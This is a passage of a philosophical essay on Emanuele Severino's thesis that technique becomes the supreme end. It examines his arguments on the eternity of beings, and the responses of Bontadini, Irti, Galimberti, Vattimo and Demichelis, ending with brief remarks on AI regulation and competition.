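Martin Heidegger seems at first to hold something similar. He translates Plato's sentence about production differently, as describing a passage from not being present to being present. For him, a craftsman who makes a bowl brings it out of concealment, and a flower that opens by itself comes out of concealment in a higher sense. On this account, things do not come from nothing. Tarquini observes that Severino could accept the account as it stands, but that Severino thinks Heidegger still has to bring absolute nothingness into becoming, despite explicitly denying it.

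The likely reason is that Heidegger ties being to time. If things become present in a new way at some point in history, by Severino's standard this new presence was nothing before. The two therefore judge technique differently. As Antonello explains, Heidegger considers it a way in which being both shows itself and withdraws, so it belongs to the truth even though it is dangerous. Severino considers it the most consistent form of an error.

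But the same question applies to Severino. If the wood is eternal and only moves in and out of view, its being in view seems to begin and end.

### Objections to the eternity of beings

Gustavo Bontadini, Severino's former teacher, answered *Ritornare a Parmenide* in the year it came out, in an essay whose Greek title means "saving the appearances". He agreed that being can't simply turn into nothing, but he held that experience shows things ceasing to be. To resolve this contradiction, he argued that the changing world must depend on an unchanging creator, which turned the problem into a proof of God. Severino replied that we don't experience things ceasing to be. When wood burns, we can no longer see it, but we can't see whether it has become nothing. This is a good reply, but it doesn't favour his own view, because nobody observes the burnt wood continuing to exist either, so the case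 for eternity rests on logic alone.

In *Destino della necessità* (1980), Severino answers the question about being in view. According to Tarquini, he holds that the happening of a thing is itself a being, and so is eternal too. This makes it hard to say what passes. If the appearing of the wood at noon and its absence at dusk are both eternal, the order in which they appear still needs explaining. Saying that the appearing itself comes into view only raises the same question again.

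Cornelio Fabro, the consultant whose opinion the Holy Office used against Severino, followed Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing what a thing is from its act of being. On this view, only God exists by nature, while a log has received its being and could lack it without contradiction. Severino rejects the distinction because he holds that a thing and its being are necessarily connected, and that Plato's great mistake was to leave them separable. For Severino, a log apart from its being would be nothing, so there would be nothing to receive being. This argument works against anyone who imagines the log waiting to exist, but Aquinas thought that God creates the whole log.

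The traditional view needs only the modest principle that a thing can't be nothing while it exists. Severino rejects the words "while it exists" because they imply a time at which the thing is nothing. But "the log is nothing" may only mean that there is no longer any such log, just as "there are no dodos" doesn't describe a group of dodos that have the property of being nothing. Read this way, the sentence doesn't identify any being with nothing. Aristotle similarly explains the ash by saying that the same matter first has the form of wood and then another form, so the wood never is ash.

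Severino could reply that the sentence is still about dodos, and that it can't be about nothing. Explaining how people can talk about things that no longer exist is a real problem. Some philosophers solve it by saying that past things exist at their own dates, much as distant cities exist in their own places. Their view is close to Severino's, but there are other solutions, and his argument needs all of them to be impossible.

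### The paradise of technique and its decline

In the last pages of *Il destino della tecnica*, Severino considers what happens once technique rules. The older forces no longer divide the Apparatus among themselves, and it satisfies human wants better than anything before it. In *Capitalismo senza futuro* (2012), he calls the end of their economic and political conflicts a *pax technica*. But technique has gained this power by giving up final truth, so its paradise can't have the truth of the episteme (1998, p. 266). Antonello follows the argument over the next two pages: even if technique solved every human problem, people would still need to know that their happiness could not be destroyed. They can't know this, and their anguish is the knowledge that there is no way out of becoming.

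Severino gives a fuller account in *La filosofia futura* (1989). Science is now hypothetical, so the happiness it produces is too, and may turn out at any moment to be an illusion. The paradise may even will its own annihilation, since on its own principles nothing is exempt from destruction. He credits Leopardi with seeing, at the start of the nineteenth century, that such a paradise could not escape destruction, because an indestructible paradise would be one more immutable.

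Severino moves too quickly from the uncertainty of a theory to the fragility of what people build with it. If engineers revise the theory behind a bridge, the bridge will stand as firmly as before. He is right that nobody could be sure that the happiness would last. Whether this would cause the deepest anguish depends on how people respond, and many already enjoy friendships and good health that they know they will lose.

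In the lecture, Severino expects the anguish to send people back to the question of truth. They may return to the episteme and begin the whole cycle again, or they may come to see that everything is eternal. He says the second outcome is inevitable in the end, because the belief in becoming is a contradiction and the overcoming of every contradiction already exists eternally. No human action can bring it about. But by his own account people have lived with this contradiction since they first appeared on earth, so a contradiction can last. And even if its overcoming exists eternally, he needs a separate argument to show that it must come into view.

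### The two senses of "destiny"

Severino uses *destino* in two senses. The first is the outcome that technique is bound to reach. Antonello points out that when Severino calls the reversal a destiny in *Capitalismo senza futuro*, he is describing how an error develops consistently. If people believe in becoming and their forces are in conflict, the rule of technique follows. The second sense, which Severino calls the "destiny of truth", is the truth that stands firm, that every being is itself and is eternal. He hears in *destino* the same root as in *episteme*, "to stand", and thinks that only this truth has the firmness the Greeks claimed for theirs.

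The rule of technique is therefore necessary only under a condition, while the truth is necessary unconditionally. The title of the 1998 book covers both, since the truth that stands firm also dooms technique to decline. The condition still doesn't leave people a choice. Tarquini explains that Severino regards free action as contradictory and thinks the civilization of technique had to appear in full before anyone could go beyond it.

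### What survives without the theory

A reader who rejects only Severino's claim that beings are eternal can still accept his whole account of how technique turns from a means into the supreme end. That account rests on the conflict between forces and the loss of binding truth, and neither requires beings to be eternal. The outlook is then darker than Severino's, because technique would still rule but nothing would guarantee its decline.

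Rejecting the argument against eternal laws weakens Severino's case more. If lasting truths are compatible with real change, a force may be right about its end and have good reason to accept defeat rather than give it up. The reversal then depends on people losing such convictions, which may happen for other reasons. Antonello discusses the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that science can't decide between conflicting values and can only work out the means to ends that people have already chosen. A society in that situation would offer technique little resistance. But Weber was describing a particular historical situation, and people in other situations may recover their convictions or form new ones.

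Tarquini adds that whoever can ask whether technique dominates everything has already partly stepped outside it. He thinks Severino's criticism of the present stays sharp without the doctrine of necessity, and may even be more valuable. That seems right, but dropping the doctrine changes the kind of claim Severino is making. On page 7 of the 1998 book, Severino places his thesis about the age of technique above the hypotheses of science. Without necessity, the reversal is itself a hypothesis about how rivals behave, which events could prove wrong.

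## How the book was received in Italy

The jurist Natalino Irti treated the reversal as a hypothesis of this kind. He accepted much of Severino's description but denied that anyone could know the outcome, and he responded to *Il destino della tecnica* directly, citing its chapters and pages. Such direct responses are rare. No review from 1998 or 1999 has been found, though newspapers may well have published some. Umberto Galimberti, a former student of Severino, recalls regularly reviewing his popular Rizzoli books for Il Sole 24 Ore and la Repubblica, so he may have reviewed this one.

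Most of the other responses concern Severino's thought in general. *Il destino dell'essere* (Spanio 2014) collects the papers from a conference that Severino attended in Venice in May 2012, along with Galimberti's memoir. Most of the papers discuss being and becoming. Salvatore Natoli, another former student, describes two generations of pupils. Those from Milan worked mainly on whether the truth about being can be denied, and those from Venice on the destiny of technique. He adds that the word *téchne* never appears in Severino's Milan writings, at least up to *Ritornare a Parmenide*. This may help explain the silence about the book, since philosophers who had been disputing Severino's theory of being since the 1960s had little reason to start again with a popular book that applied it.

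### Can law govern technique?

Irti and Severino began their debate in Catania in February 2000, and Laterza published their *Dialogo su diritto e tecnica* the following year. Irti thinks that law is itself a technique, whereas people who fear technique often hope that law will restrain it from outside. Legislators choose an end, which is always to make other people behave in a certain way, and they use force against anyone who refuses. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen called this a "social technique", and Irti sees it as one will to power among others.

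In his paper in Spanio's volume, Irti imagines a new method of human fertilisation, or of reading a person's thoughts and memories. Legislators can permit it, forbid it or make it compulsory, for political, economic, religious or moral reasons. If they forbid it, the power of law conflicts with the power of the new technique, and Irti says nobody can predict which will prevail.

In the fifth chapter of the 1998 book, Severino accepts that some forces still try to control becoming without claiming to place it in an eternal order. Irti counts law among them. Severino writes that technique is the most powerful of these forces because it is destined to become the end they all serve. This reverses his main argument, in which the other forces give way to technique because it makes them powerful. Technique's power and the other forces' surrender could reinforce each other, but Severino's argument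 is circular if he infers the power from the surrender and the surrender from the power.

Irti first objects that exclusive ends, which Severino regards as a weakness, give law its strength. A norm rules out every contrary norm, and each legal order, like a religion, claims its people entirely. He asks why an abstract capacity to achieve ends should overpower a will that concentrates on one end and has coercion behind it.

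The question is a good one, because a capacity has no effect until someone uses it. A government that bans a treatment can usually stop a clinic from selling it, but this is harder when a neighbouring country allows the treatment and patients can travel. Severino's argument is about this kind of competition, which Irti's example of a single legislator leaves out.

The second objection concerns Severino's claim that legal reasoning is coming to resemble technical and scientific reasoning, so that even the demand for laws on genetic practices shows the growing dominion of technique. Irti replies that such laws regulate genetics rather than use it as a means, much as a speed limit regulates cars without being a way of driving them. If he is right, the reversal of means into end can't begin here, because these laws don't treat genetics as a means in the first place.

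Irti concedes, however, that law uses one technique, force. A modern state enforces its laws with databases, laboratories and weapons, and has to keep improving them because criminals and other states improve theirs. Severino could therefore say that law depends on the Apparatus even when it forbids one of the Apparatus's products. This dependence gives a state a strong reason to promote some techniques, but the state can still forbid others. For example, many countries with well-equipped police forces ban human cloning.

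According to Irti, Severino answered that technique itself produces norms, or compels legislators to produce the norms that favour it. Irti tests this on a case from the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his armaments minister. At the Nuremberg trials, prosecutors accused Admiral Karl Dönitz of sinking ships without warning, contrary to an international agreement. As Speer tells it, the judges cleared him of this charge because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had fought in the same way in the Pacific. Speer concluded that aircraft and better methods of detection had annulled a legal norm. Irti disagrees, arguing that all the parties had already abandoned the agreement and that the military technique of states had defeated it.

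The judges found that Dönitz had broken the agreement, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches. The rule therefore survived without a penalty, and by Irti's own definition a rule that nobody can enforce isn't law. It lost its force because a submarine that surfaced to give a warning became an easy target, which also fits Severino's account. But the same governments hardly used poison gas in battle in Europe, although they had large stocks of it. International law prohibited gas too, but fear of retaliation was probably a large part of the reason they held back. Competition can therefore preserve a limit as well as destroy one, which supports Irti's view that only events will show who wins.

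### Galimberti and the age of technique

Galimberti published *Psiche e techne* in 1999, a year after Severino's book, and dedicated it to him. Galimberti opens by saying that technique has become the environment that surrounds and forms people. He says its only criteria are function and efficiency, and that it puts the requirements of the technical apparatus before those of human beings. Severino had already described this reversal and used the word "apparatus".

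But Galimberti wants to show how people change in the age of technique, which is partly a question for psychology. Karl Jaspers, a philosopher and psychiatrist he had met in Basel, encouraged him to study the psychology of lived experience. Galimberti also denies that technique has an end of its own.

According to Galimberti's memoir in Spanio's volume, Severino once told him that he treated melancholy only at the "ontic" level, as a fact about particular beings, without asking what it is to be. Galimberti agreed. Severino made the same complaint about *Psiche e techne* in a very critical review in the Corriere della Sera and in some thirty pages in the journal Teoria. He urged Galimberti to bring out the philosophical basis of his work, to make their many points of agreement clearer. Galimberti understood this as another call to return to ontology. He declined, saying that Severino was already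 there, at a level he could never reach.

Severino was right that something is missing from Galimberti's account. A procedure is efficient only at achieving some result, so a reader may ask what the apparatus is efficient at. Galimberti could answer that it performs whatever task comes next and has no overall purpose. This answer is easier to defend than Severino's view, but it gives less reason to think that the process can't stop.

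Galimberti's *Psiche e techne* drew a substantial response from theologians. *Destino della tecnica e fine dell'uomo?* (Bongiovanni 2001), a seventeen-page article in the journal *Rassegna di teologia*, discusses that book, although its title makes it look like a late review of Severino's.

### Vattimo and the people behind the machines

The Turin philosopher Gianni Vattimo, best known for "weak thought", which gives up the claim to final truths, thought that technique only looks independent. As Caiano reports, he argued in *La questione della tecnica oggi* that technique has no internal tendency to grow and needs investments and decisions from people in a position to make them. He called its supposed neutrality a mask for those who can bend it to their own ends. In his view, what looks like the rule of machines is therefore still the rule of one class over another, and people can fight it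 politically.

This contradicts Severino's claim that the Apparatus has a supreme end in itself. Vattimo is right that no laboratory pays for itself. But Severino also says that governments and companies make these decisions, though he thinks their rivals leave them no alternative. So the two disagree about whether those in charge could decide otherwise. Vattimo has to explain why a more equal society that had taken control of technique wouldn't face the same pressure from less equal ones. Severino has to explain why the pressure leaves no choice, when governments facing similar rivals spend very different shares of their income on research and weapons.

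Severino and Vattimo had already debated in 1986 on Vattimo's television programme *La clessidra*, on the public channel Raitre. Vattimo objected that if being is stable and can't not be, human history makes no sense, because people live by remembering and planning. Severino replied that Vattimo was relying on two connected faiths, in becoming and in freedom, and treating both as beyond dispute. The reply also applies to emancipation, because people who try to free themselves assume they can bring about something that did not exist before. For Severino, the same belief makes technique possible.

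However, this reply works only for someone who accepts Severino's theory of being. Nearly everyone shares the ordinary belief in change, and the reply gives them no reason to expect political action to fail. To give them one, Severino needs the argument from competition. Caiano notes that Severino considers acting against technique pointless but understanding it important. Vattimo wanted philosophy to help change the world, and he feared a technical order in which everything was planned and nothing new could happen.

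Pietro Barcellona, a jurist who also wrote on philosophy, raised a related difficulty at the Venice conference. If the triumph of technique completes the history of the West, eternal being seems to have developed in time. But if that triumph is only the appearing of something that always existed, it may disappear again, and an earlier age may return. Either way, Barcellona doubted that the present was a final stage.

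Severino's remarks at the round table answer Barcellona only indirectly. He compared part of his work to that of scientists who let a virus grow to see everything it can do. He wanted to follow the error of the West to its last consequences, including the complete victory of technique, because he thought truth gains strength by negating error in its strongest form. This explains why someone who considers technique an error takes its side against the tradition, but not why the error must run its full course, which is what Barcellona questioned.

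### Demichelis and capitalism

The sociologist Lelio Demichelis wrote an article for the newspaper *La Stampa*, quoted by the Fondazione Bassetti, about *Tecnica e architettura*, a book in which Severino applies the thesis to building. Demichelis largely endorses Severino's claim that technique now uses the pursuit of profit for its own growth, but asks how people can resist a power that deprives their lives of meaning.

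In his later work, Demichelis treats technique and capitalism as a single system, "techno-capitalism". On this view, neither takes over from the other, and changing technique requires changing capitalism. Much in ordinary working life supports him. When a warehouse measures how many parcels an employee packs in an hour, for example, it is hard to say whether the measurement serves efficiency or profit.

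The best evidence for Severino is the Soviet Union, which built power stations, missiles and a space programme without private shareholders, so technique and capitalism can exist apart. Some Marxists answer that the Soviet state was capitalist because it took the surplus from its workers and reinvested it. On that definition, almost any industrialising state is capitalist, and Demichelis's position becomes much harder to test. But even if technique and capitalism can exist apart, it doesn't follow that technique must prevail where the two exist together.

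### The thesis in the newspapers

On 18 April 2003, during the Iraq war, the Gazzetta di Parma published an interview in which Severino called the war an aspect of economic conflict. The Fondazione Bassetti reproduces his remarks from the interview on religious fundamentalism. He argued that Christian and Islamic culture share roots in rational philosophy, citing Thomas Aquinas and the Persian philosopher Avicenna. He predicted that fundamentalist demands would seem to prevail for a time, but that technique, by which he meant the alliance of technological thinking with contemporary philosophy, would then subordinate them.

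Severino gave no date for his prediction, so it is hard to see what could refute it. The Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021, but a follower of Severino can say that this belongs to the period in which fundamentalism seems to prevail. Militant groups' use of drones and social media doesn't confirm the prediction either, since a group may use modern tools for decades without giving up its faith.

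The foundation's page presents Severino as a follower of Heidegger and a critic of technological society. Natoli thinks such descriptions mislead people into taking Severino for an admirer of the past or an environmentalist. A humanist critic believes that people could use technique well if they remembered that man is the end. But Severino sees no sense in correcting technique or judging it by its consequences, which Natoli says are often good individually. Demichelis's question about how to resist technique therefore has no practical answer in Severino's philosophy.

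Two sympathetic reviews from 2025 discuss *Emanuele Severino giornalista*, in which Paolo Barbieri arranges Severino's journalism by subject. Bertozzi (2025), in *Emanuele Severino, sottosuolo filosofico, tecnica e guerra*, calls Severino an acute observer of national and international politics and names war and the dominion of technique among the book's central themes. The reviewer for L'Unità (2025), who had studied under Severino at the Catholic University, credits him with foresight and attributes it to the "truth" of his philosophical system and to his reasoning about how technique prevails over ideologies.

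A correct forecast is weak evidence for a whole system, especially when admirers pick out the successes afterwards. Luigi Perissinotto, then head of the Venice philosophy department, gives a related warning in his preface to Spanio's volume. Severino judges Marxism, Christianity and liberalism by how consistently each follows the nihilism he thinks they share. This simplifies them, which Perissinotto considers a merit in a model for interpreting history but a fault if people mistake the model for the logic of history.

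### Digital technology and artificial intelligence

Some recent Italian writers discuss artificial intelligence in similar terms. In *Carlo Galli e il controllo della tecnica* (November 2025), Demichelis recalls the motto of the 1933 Chicago world's fair, "Science finds, industry applies, man conforms". He argues that people conformed to the assembly line and the atomic bomb, and are now conforming to digital technology and AI. In his view, this habit hides a real loss of freedom and democracy, and people's refusal to think for themselves. His criticism assumes that people could have refused to conform, which Severino's doctrine of necessity rules out.

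Nicoletta Cusano is closer to Severino and directs *La filosofia futura*, the journal he founded in 2013. But her paradox of technique, which she connects with AI, includes an ethical need to set limits, whereas Severino held that no limit can bind technique as long as people believe in becoming. Both sides can find support in AI. Companies and governments often say they can't slow down because their rivals won't, which is the pressure Severino described. Yet the European Union has banned some uses of AI by law, including social scoring, and Irti's question of which power will prevail is still open there.
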